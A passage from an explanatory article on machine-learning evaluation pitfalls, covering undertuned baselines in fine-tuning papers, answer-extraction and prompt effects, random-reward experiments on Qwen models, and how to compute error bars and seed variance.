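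The result is less clear outside mathematics. SRFT's published average on three tests of science and general knowledge is 62.5%, compared with 59.9% for the corrected two-stage method. The researchers also accept that mixed training might help a model that has already had proper supervised fine-tuning, which none of the rival papers tried. The critique therefore overturns the published claims that mixed training beats two-stage training at mathematics, but it doesn't show that mixed training is useless.

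An earlier independent comparison gives it some support. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training in two stages worked best for the general model Qwen2.5-7B. They fitted curves to the training results to estimate the highest score each method could reach, and LUFFY's was the highest among the mixed methods. But the two-stage method had 889,000 worked solutions, while the mixed methods used a subset of about 37,000, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra data. They also ran the mixed methods with their inventors' recommended settings, although the inventors had developed the methods on other models. On the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY and HPT (which they call UPT) reached good scores with less computing power.

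### How a faulty baseline survives

Despite the correction, the version of Huang and colleagues' paper in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, still gives the old scores of 44.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 48.2% for two stages.

In October 2026, six months after the critique, *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced another mixed method and reported the best results yet. Every number in its table's four rows for standard training methods matches Huang and colleagues' table to the last digit, and the paper does not cite the correction. MOER averages 49.1% on the six maths tests, which is 0.9 points above the old two-stage score but below the 52.2% that the Swiss team got from supervised fine-tuning alone. The two teams may have tested their models somewhat differently, but that difference would have to account for more than 3 points to put MOER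 ahead of even that simpler method.

Zhong and colleagues also retrained the rival mixed methods, and these results call for caution too. Their version of Prefix-RFT scored 44.3%, 7.5 points less than its inventors had reported. Their version of TRAPO scored 2.0%, compared with 19.0% for the untrained base model. Zhong and colleagues blame the design of the two methods, and say that TRAPO's training collapsed because it relied too heavily on expert solutions. They may be right, but a method that makes a model much worse is a poor baseline whatever the cause. ReLIFT, however, scored 48.6%, slightly more than the 47.8% in Huang and colleagues' table. The claim that MOER is the best method depends on its half-point lead over ReLIFT.

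The settings probably matter. Zhong and colleagues gave the expert solutions half as much weight on one of their models as on two others. For a programming task, they had to change one of LUFFY's settings to keep its training stable. If a method needs such adjustments for different models or tasks, a baseline run with its original settings is at a disadvantage.

Faulty testing software can lower a baseline's score, just as faulty training software can. *Faster and Better?* (2026) examined ways of making robot-control models run faster. When the researchers repaired one benchmark's software, the unaccelerated model's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, and the model moved from last place to first.

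### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

Physicists have found the same pattern on a larger scale in fluid simulation, where the baselines involve no machine learning. Computers simulate fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time. Standard numerical methods solve these equations well but slowly, so many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster.

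McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method in this way. They checked whether each paper followed two rules. It had to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard method also runs faster when it is less accurate. It also had to use an efficient standard method for the problem. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and 14 had a strong baseline.

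They then repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines. In seven, the standard method beat the neural network.

| Claim in the original paper | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|
| Neural network 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Neural network 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Neural network 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

For their sample of ten, McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, where standard methods are especially good, so seven out of ten may not hold for the field as a whole. The 79% also depends on their judgement of which methods count as efficient, although they counted a paper as passing whenever they were unsure. The papers with strong baselines tended to claim smaller improvements, as one would expect if weak baselines produced many of the large ones.

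McGreivy and Hakim attribute this partly to a lack of expertise, but more to a bias towards positive results. Choosing the best numerical method for a given equation is hard even for specialists, and machine-learning researchers often aren't specialists. Researchers also tend to run experiments and report results that favour the new method. McGreivy and Hakim found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. They took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. Only 12% reported the networks' speed relative to a standard method. By contrast, 80% of the 76 papers that claimed a win mentioned it in the abstract.

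### What happens when someone tunes the old method

Researchers have been finding undertuned baselines for years. In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used an automatic search to tune several kinds of language model, and the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had been reported to surpass it. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation systems from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple, well-tuned methods often beat six of those. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested methods for training a network to measure how similar two images are, and found that the progress reported over more than a decade was marginal at best.

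Besides too little tuning, a baseline can also get too little training. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) re-examines the common belief that reinforcement learning teaches models skills they can apply widely, while supervised fine-tuning only makes them memorise. The usual comparison gives reinforcement learning eight attempts at each problem but supervised fine-tuning only one correct solution. When the researchers gave supervised fine-tuning as many correct solutions per problem as reinforcement learning had produced, its results on other kinds of reasoning improved greatly. When they also matched the total number of attempts, it did about as well as reinforcement learning.

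Whether the original comparison was unfair depends on what it is used to claim. Collecting many correct solutions to each problem costs money, and a team with only one solution per problem may well do better with reinforcement learning. But the comparison could not show that imitation itself prevents a model from generalising, because the two methods also learned from different amounts of data.

### Reporting how hard the team tried

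Readers can judge whether a baseline had a fair chance only if they know how much tuning each method received. Suppose a team tries random settings for a method, and each trial is equally likely to score 70%, 72%, 74% or 76%. The expected score from one trial is 73%. With more trials, the team can keep the best result, so its expected score is higher.

| Number of trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
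| 1 | 73.0% |
| 2 | 74.3% |
| 4 | 75.2% |
| 8 | 75.8% |

If the team tries four settings of its own method and one of an equally good baseline, the extra trials alone give its method an expected lead of 2.2 points. One of the SMOTE studies mentioned earlier tried 294 configurations of its own method and two of the baseline.

In *Show Your Work*, published in 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed that papers report the expected best score for each number of trials. The calculation starts from the chance that a single trial scores v or less, written F(v). All n trials score v or less with probability F(v)ⁿ, so this is also the chance that the best of them does. If a team has run B random trials and sorted their scores from lowest to highest as v₁, v₂, …, v_B, it can estimate the expected best of n trials as

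E(n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all B scores. The term in brackets is the estimated probability that vᵢ is the best of the n. For n = 4 in the example, the probability of 76% being the best is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%.

The team can use scores it already has from tuning, so the calculation needs no extra training. The scores should come from the development set, since choosing settings by their test scores would inflate the result. The estimate tends to be slightly too low, especially when n is close to B, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. The formula also assumes that the team chose its settings at random, so it doesn't apply if a researcher looked at each result before deciding what to try next, as often happens in tuning.

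Plotting E(n) for two methods can show that the winner depends on the number of trials. Suppose an older method scores 74% with any reasonable settings, and the new one has the four possible scores above. The older method leads by 74% to 73% after one trial, but the new method leads by 75.2% to 74% after four. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons in which a larger or smaller budget would have reversed the conclusion.

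Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a sensible default, but it isn't always fair. One trial of reinforcement learning can take far more computation than one of supervised fine-tuning, so a team might match total computation instead. An older method may need fewer trials because other researchers have already found good settings for it, although those settings help only if they suit the new model and data. A new method with six adjustable settings needs a wider search than an old one with two, and users would want to know about this disadvantage.

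Even a short description of how a baseline was tuned is useful. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which trains LUFFY as a baseline, gives LUFFY's main settings and reports trying three values (0.01, 0.1 and 0.2) for the one that controls how LUFFY learns from expert solutions. That is a small search, but a reader can compare it with the effort spent on the new method. Readers can't make this comparison for a copied baseline unless the earlier team recorded its search. The four copied rows in the *MOER* table came from a single faulty line of work, and a reader could not have detected the fault from the numbers alone.

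## Prompts, answer formats and scoring rules

A well-trained baseline can still score low if the team tests it badly. The term M in the sum for D is the effect of using two different evaluation setups.

### From question to score

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gives an example from the science test ARC-Challenge. Anna has run 100 metres in a certain time, and the model has to pick her average speed from four options. The right one is B, 5 metres per second. Two teams could give this question to the same model and record different results, because their setups can differ at seven steps:

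1. The team words the prompt. It may show only the question and its options, or also ask the model to reason step by step and put the final letter in a particular place.
2. The team may add worked examples, which show the expected form of an answer as well as how to reach it.
3. The model may get tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code.
4. The team chooses sampling settings. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the likeliest next token, and higher temperatures give other tokens more of a chance. A setting called top-p excludes the least likely ones.
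5. A length limit cuts off responses that run too long.
6. A program called an answer extractor searches the response for the final answer.
7. A scoring rule compares that answer with the correct one. It may or may not accept "5 m/s" in place of "B".

Published papers often differ at several of these steps. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the setups that developers of 21 reasoning models used for AIME 2024. Some ran the test once at a temperature of 0 and allowed 3,000 tokens, while others averaged 64 runs at 0.6 and allowed 32,768. In the paper's own experiments, changing only the temperature changed scores by up to 15%, and changing top-p changed them by up to 8%. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8%.

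Errors in answer extraction can distort a score more than any of these. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes an extractor that could read only 44% of one model's answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong. A much smaller fault could create the lead in the invented example, where the baseline scored 75.0% on 2,000 questions and the new model scored 78.0% on 400. If the earlier team's extractor had missed 60 correct answers, the baseline's true score would also be 78.0%.

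### Why fine-tuned models tend to benefit

Fine-tuning usually gives a model practice in the test's answer format, because the training examples or the reward function use the same format. A base model without that practice may choose the right option but lose the point for writing it in the wrong place.

Lyu measured how much of a gain can arise this way, comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, where models usually put the final answer in a box (a typesetting command that draws a frame around it). On the question about Anna, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended by giving its answer, B, in a plain sentence, while the trained model put B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong.

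Lyu then used five answer extractors to score both models' saved responses to 500 ARC-Challenge questions. Four came from public code, and the fifth is new and accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text.

| Where the extractor looks | Trained model's gain over the base model |
|---|---|
| Only in the box (two extractors) | 30.6 points |
| In the box or in the text (Lyu's own) | 9.8 points |
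| In the box, then for a letter in the text | 1.0 point |
| For a line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

All of these results come from the same responses. Lyu uses "format gain" for the part of a gain that disappears with the new extractor. For the box-only extractors, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the total gain. The remaining 9.8 points is still an overestimate, because the extractor in the third row found base-model answers that Lyu's missed.

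With Lyu's extractor, the average gain across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. That figure pools only the comparisons with a clear gain, and the share drops to 75% when every comparison with any difference is included. The share was 77% when language models, rather than the extractor, read a sample of the full responses.

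Lyu generated the responses with new prompts and chose which extractors to apply to which tests, so the 82% does not describe any published result. The format share also varies by model, and was only about 2% in a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly all its answers when the prompt asked for a box.

A length limit can favour a fine-tuned model too, if training has made its responses shorter. In their Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos first limited the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to 1,536 tokens per question. It failed to reach an answer on 670 of 1,000 questions and scored 20.8. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2. Their best fine-tuned version scored 76.5, so fine-tuning appears to raise the score by 55.7 points if the base model is held to the lower limit, but to lower it by 0.7 if the base model is given the higher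 one.

### A new skill, an old skill or a new format

A model's score can rise after fine-tuning because it has learned to solve problems it could not solve before. The score can also rise because the model makes more use of a method it could already use, a change researchers call elicitation. Or the model may have learned only where to write its answers, without getting better at the problems. Users may welcome any of these changes, but only the first supports a claim that training taught the model to reason.

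Suppose fine-tuning raises a score from 50% to 70%. A team can divide up the gain without any more training:

1. It rescores both models' saved responses with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer. If the base model rises to 58% and the fine-tuned model stays at 70%, then 8 of the 20 points came from format.
2. It tries better prompts and worked examples on both models, and chooses between them on separate questions. If the base model reaches 66% and the fine-tuned model still gets 70%, another 8 points came from a skill that the base model already had.
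3. It tests both models on fresh questions to see whether the last 4 points hold up there. If they do, they may reflect a new skill.

The final step can't prove that the skill is new, since an untried prompt might have brought it out of the base model. Some researchers therefore give the base model many attempts at each problem. Lyu cites a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when both had a few attempts, but worse when both had many. The base models could evidently reach many of the right answers already, though with enough attempts some correct answers will be lucky guesses.

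For a model trained with reinforcement learning, another check is to repeat the training with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. If the score rises as much as before, the original gain is poor evidence that the model learned from correct answers.

### What random rewards did to Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. They released their first results in May 2025 and a paper with different numbers in June. The May figures below come from a post by one of the researchers on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

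| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, May | Gain on MATH-500, June |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 24.6 points | 29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 21.2 points | 24.1 points |
| Any answer in a box | 19.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Chance | 15.8 points | 21.4 points |

Longer training probably explains part of the change. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, shows an early chart of results after 150 training steps, while the June figures are for 300. For step 150, the June paper reports gains of 15.6 points with random rewards and 22.0 with the reward for a box. But the gain with correct rewards was already 28.8 points at that step, so training length doesn't explain the first row.

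With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The two OLMo models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. A team that tested a new kind of reward only on Qwen could easily credit it with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code while it reasons, even when it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of responses without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%.

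They also brought out the habit without any training, by making each response begin with a sentence that announced a solution in Python. This raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The rise is strong evidence of elicitation, because a sentence in a prompt cannot teach a model to solve maths problems.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. This suggests that the 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxed answers came mostly from the use of code and does not measure the effect of format alone.

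Correct rewards did teach the model something more. They had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random rewards did much better on the older tests, and one possible reason is contamination, which an earlier section discussed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the cause still open because the competing studies used different prompts, training settings and models.

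*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that training prompts matter as well as the model. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve a maths problem. Results differed sharply between the two conditions, as they did with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which random rewards then happen to strengthen.

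Kirouane and Petrocheilos used random rewards as a control for their reinforcement learning. One of their fine-tuned Greek models left out the answer line that the prompt asked for on 24.1% of questions. Training with real rewards cut this to 2.5%, while random rewards only reduced it to 22.1%, so the model had learned the format from the real rewards. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2% with real rewards and to 74.0% with random rewards. They do not claim the increase with real rewards as a gain because chance could explain it.

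### The starting scores in seven papers

Shao and colleagues measured their gains from a starting score of 49.4%, which is disputed. In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined *Spurious Rewards* and six other popular papers on reinforcement learning. Some of these papers describe training a model on a single example or rewarding it for its own confidence. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's starting score with the score that the model's developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had reported for the same model.

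In most of the papers, the model's score before training was well below the one reported elsewhere. In "quite a few cases", even its score after training was lower than the one other evaluators had found before training. Chandak and colleagues suggest causes such as unsuitable answer formats, extractors that missed answers, poorly chosen temperatures, different length limits and a lack of worked examples.

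For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they preferred a starting score of 64.3%. With that baseline, the June gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 to 6.5. The 13.8-point gain from rewarding boxed answers becomes a 1.1-point loss.

These recalculated gains have the usual weakness of a copied baseline, since the scores before and after training come from different setups. A better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues also accept that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model that saw no worked examples with a base model that did, but they argue that training which really improves reasoning should at least beat worked examples, which require no training. The essay is good evidence that nobody knew how large the gains were, but weaker evidence that there were none. The dispute would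 be easier to settle if researchers released their trained models and individual responses, as the essay recommends.

Two weeks later, *Spurious Rewards* reported results that support the higher starting score. Shao and colleagues had tested the untrained model on MATH-500 with five prompts.

| Prompt | Score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
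| From Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of trained models | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The best prompt was a block of lorem ipsum, the filler text designers use to test page layouts. With it, the untrained model came within 2.0 points of the model trained on random rewards. The share of readable answers rose by 5.2 points while the score rose by 19.4, so readability explains only part of the improvement. Shao and colleagues note that irrelevant text does not always help.

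They also trained the model with different prompts. Its scores with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt differed by up to 13.8 points before training but were similar afterwards. Much of the gain that a paper reports on this model can therefore depend on which prompt it used to test the untrained version. Wu and colleagues, who studied contamination in the same model, also found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, sharply lowered the base model's score. They concluded that its starting score was probably an underestimate.

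None of this affects the comparison between rewards, because Shao and colleagues tested every version in the same way. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points (29.1 against 21.4), whatever the model's starting score. They kept both figures when they revised the paper in February 2026, but now add that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Scoring faults in the Greek study

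Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that an error in their own scoring gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. Their prompts asked for the answer on a separate final line, but their first scorer ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the response. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of the wrong ones. This penalised models that explained their answers. The advantage disappeared once the scorer read the requested line first.

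Another fault made fine-tuning look worse. All 12 of their fine-tuned models had scored lower than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, and they concluded that fine-tuning had made the models forget something. When they repeated 300 of the questions and asked for only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. A gain that small on 300 questions could be luck, but the result led them to withdraw the claim about forgetting.

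Asking for only a letter does not suit every test. On logic puzzles, it reduced the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because the model needed to write out its reasoning.

Their scorer also misread Greek numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but the scorer read it as 17.5. One model wrote six answers in this form, and the scorer marked five of them wrong although they were right. It could also turn a correct 3,5 into 35. The effect on the study was under half a point, but the fault penalises models for writing numbers as Greek speakers do, and tests in English would never reveal it.

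Fine-tuning does not always improve a model's answer format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models often left out the requested line, so the setup tended to make them look worse. For their main Qwen model, the researchers also calculated scores from only the responses that included the line.

| Questions | Loss from fine-tuning, all responses | Loss, only responses in the requested form |
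|---|---|---|
| Maths | 9.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Commonsense | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Logic | 5.3 points | 3.2 points |

They conclude that much of the apparent loss came from not following format instructions. That is plausible for maths, but the calculation may overstate the fine-tuned model's performance. It excludes 18% of that model's maths responses and 46% of its logic responses, and if models tend to break the format on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier. Lyu's extractor avoids this problem by counting a response as wrong when it finds no answer, so a model can't improve its score by skipping questions.

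Another of their experiments suggests that format is not the whole explanation. They gave a fine-tuned version of Gpt-OSS-20B a small amount of extra training on how to end a response. On commonsense questions, the share of responses without the requested final line fell from 83.5% to 25.7%, but accuracy barely changed, from 53.7% to 53.3%. The scorer already searched the rest of the text when the line was missing, so it had probably found most of the correct answers before the extra training.

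Another error came from a default setting. While checking a later model, they ran the original again on the same day and found that only 1.1% of its responses lacked the requested line, compared with 24% earlier. The software had switched off the model's reasoning without warning. They caught the mistake only because they had repeated a measurement whose result they already knew, a check that takes little effort for any team that re-runs a baseline.

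### Setups and the newest models

The setup still matters, even with better models. Suppose a new model scores 100% on a reasoning test in a setup adapted to it, and 70% in the standard setup. A competitor that scored 85% in the standard setup would appear 15 points ahead or behind, depending on which of the new model's scores the competitor's developers copied.

For agents, the setup also includes the scaffold, the software around the model. In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, which raised scores significantly. It retested the most important models and now shows only results from the new version by default. The upgrade also changed the token limits and the environment in which the tasks run, so the increase can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. A team that tested a fine-tuned model on the new version but copied the base model's score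 from the old one would count the upgrade's effect as part of the gain from fine-tuning.

Small details of Epoch's setup can also decide whether a solution passes. Epoch tells models in its prompt not to change a project's tests. Without that warning, a model might rename a function and update the tests to match, and its sound solution would then fail the original tests. Epoch also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix, so that models can't look it up.

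### The same prompt or the best prompt

An identical prompt for every model seems the obvious way to make a comparison fair. But someone has to choose that prompt, and if it is the one the team used for fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model has practised with it and the base model has not. Suppose two prompts give these scores:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model | 72% | 68% |

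Fine-tuning appears to raise the score by 12 points with prompt A and lower it by 2 with prompt B. If each model is tested with its better prompt, the gain is 2 points. A paper could report any of these three results and truthfully describe its procedure as fair.

For the method claim, it is usually right to compare the models using the best prompt for each, because a gain that a different prompt would also have produced is a poor reason to fine-tune. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend the same approach for temperature and top-p. But choosing prompts is a form of tuning, so a team that tries 50 prompts on its own model and two on the baseline has undertuned the baseline. Each model should get a similar number of trials, and the team should choose prompts using questions that are not in the test set.

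Using an identical prompt makes more sense for the task claim if the prompt resembles what users will write. Most people don't test several phrasings before they ask a question, so they benefit from a model that works with whatever they type. Averaging over several ordinary prompts is then better than relying on one, which might suit a model by accident.

As a compromise between giving all models the same tools and tailoring tools to each model, Epoch offers every model two ways to edit files, one in the style of Anthropic's tools and one in the style of OpenAI's. Each model can use the more familiar style.

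When a team has only a published score for the baseline, it can't run that baseline with new prompts. It can follow the earlier paper's setup as closely as the description allows, and test its fine-tuned model and the base model in both that setup and its preferred one. If the fine-tuned model beats the published score only in the preferred setup, the setup probably explains the lead. Lyu recommends that papers also name the extractor behind each score, report how many of the base model's responses it could extract an answer from, and rescore the saved responses with a second extractor. Rescoring needs no new training and runs on an ordinary laptop.

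## Chance differences between scores

Two equally good systems will rarely get exactly the same score, even on the same questions and in the same evaluation setup. The term e in the sum for D is this chance difference, and the last of the seven premises is that the lead is too large for e to explain.

### Questions, answers and training runs

Luck affects a score in three ways. The questions are a sample of those the benchmark's makers could have written, and a different sample might have favored the other model. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. The same training recipe with a new seed produces a slightly different model, which may score differently.

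| Source of chance | Does the usual error bar cover it? | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions are on the test | Yes | Use more questions |
| Which answers the model happened to give | Yes | Have the model answer each question several times |
| Which training run the team kept | No | Train several times and average the scores |

The usual error bar comes from the standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically move if someone repeated the test with new questions. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n questions,

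SE = √[s(1 − s)/n].

About 95% of the time, the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance = (V + W)/n.

V measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and W is the average variation between its answers to a single question. If the model answers each question K times, W shrinks to W/K but V stays the same. In Miller's example, W is twice V, so two answers per question cut the score's variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

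Some papers instead run the whole test several times and report the spread between the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this spread doesn't include the variation due to the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones.

Luck in the training run matters for a claim about the method, because the next team to use the method will get a different run. It doesn't matter for a claim about a particular released model's score, since users get that same model whether or not its training was lucky.

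The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Miller cites DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, and accounting for this triples the standard error. MGSM has the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. Treating them as 2,500 unrelated questions gives a standard error of 0.86 points instead of the correct 1.62.

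### The error on the invented 3-point lead

In the invented example, the new model scored 78.0% on 400 questions and the baseline's published score was 75.0% on 2,000. Their standard errors are 2.1 and 1.0 points. For two separate tests, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(2.07² + 0.97²) = 2.3 points.

The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 2.3, or roughly −1.5 to +7.5 points. The new model could be slightly worse than the baseline or much better. The true standard error is probably a little smaller, because the 400 questions are among the 2,000, but the team can't calculate how much smaller from the two averages alone.

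Re-running the baseline allows a better comparison. Suppose the team does this on its own 400 questions, the baseline scores 75.0% again, and the answers divide as follows.

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 282 | 30 |
| New model wrong | 18 | 70 |

The new model's lead comes entirely from the 48 questions on which only one system was right. A paired comparison uses this information. If b is the number of questions that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the baseline gets right,

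SE = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n} = 1.7 points.

The interval narrows to about −0.4 to +6.4 points, which still includes zero. A fair coin tossed 48 times would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time.

If the team re-ran the baseline but compared only the two averages, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points. This is larger than with the published score, because the baseline's result would come from 400 questions instead of 2,000. To reduce the role of chance, the team has to compare the two models' answers question by question.

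A paired comparison isn't possible with only a published average, because the average doesn't show which questions the baseline got right. If two models score 78.0% and 75.0% on the same 400 questions, there could be anywhere from 12 to 188 questions that one got right and the other got wrong. With 12, all in the new model's favour, the standard error of the difference would be under 1 point and the lead would be clearly significant. With 188, the standard error would be 3.4 points, more than the lead itself. Šuppa and Kopčan faced this problem when they compared Jev with published classifiers.

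Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the averages. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score. In the example, that would be 2.1 points, a little above the 1.7 calculated from the full answers. The rule applies only if both systems answered the same questions.

Pairing helps more when each model also answers every question many times. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two models that score about 50%, the difference must be at least 11 points to count as significant when only the averages are compared, 8 when answers are paired, and 2 to 4 when paired answers are averaged over many attempts.

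### How many questions are enough

A team can work out before it starts whether its test is large enough. If v is the variance of the question-by-question difference between two systems and δ is the true gain, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ. In the paired example, v is 0.119, so detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,040 questions. The invented benchmark has 2,000, so translating about half of them would have been enough. With 400 questions, the gain must be at least about 4.8 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

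Translating more questions would not tell the team whether another training run would have done as well.

### The same training, three times

Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks trying to raise the accuracy of their Greek models with new training data before they checked how much accuracy varied by chance. To check, they trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions.

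| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. The error bar of ±3.4 points for a test of this size covers only the choice of questions.

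Two of the runs are almost identical, so the differences between seeds may come more from an occasional bad run than from steady variation. Some of the drop in scores reflects a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of skill. With one new seed, a model's accuracy on logic puzzles whose correct answer is "true" fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it had begun to answer "unknown" instead.

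To find out how many runs a reliable comparison would need, they used the formula

runs per version = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, here 4.4 points, and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.28 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting it. Their largest single effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 runs of each version, and an effect of 3.2 points would need about 40. They could afford neither.

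Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Three runs per version would be enough to detect the 6.3-point effect if σ were at the lower end, but about 400 would be needed at the upper end. The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which they don't when a recipe usually works but occasionally fails.

One accuracy effect remained statistically significant. Across 15 separately trained versions, those trained only on reasoning examples scored an average of 6.9 points higher than those also trained on general examples (p = 0.0008). This difference is smaller than the 7.7-point gap between seeds, but it compares averages, which vary less than single runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and the versions split eight to seven, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points.

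Chance also limits what a team can conclude when it finds no difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared 15,607 examples selected for the structure of their reasoning with the same number drawn at random. The scores were 69.5 for the selected examples and 69.0 for the random ones, and they concluded that selection has no effect. They had predicted a gain of more than 2 points, but by their own formula they would have needed about 100 runs per version to detect a 2-point gain. Selection may have helped a little without their detecting it.

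### How typical the Greek result is

Other studies have found much less variation between training runs. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models three times each as a control, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points on MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP. The small amount of training data may have limited the effect of the seed.

Scores also vary more between runs on smaller tests. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three models that answer questions using a search tool, with five seeds for each. The standard deviation across seeds was about 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Scores varied slightly less for the model trained by supervised fine-tuning than for the two trained by reinforcement learning.

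How much scores vary between seeds also depends on the training method. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examined ways for a model to improve by training on its own answers. STaR, which keeps only solutions that reach the correct answer, raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points on three seeds. A method based on majority votes among the model's answers raised it by 4.0 points on one seed and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 on the others. A team that had tried only the seed with the 4.0-point gain would have reported that both methods work.

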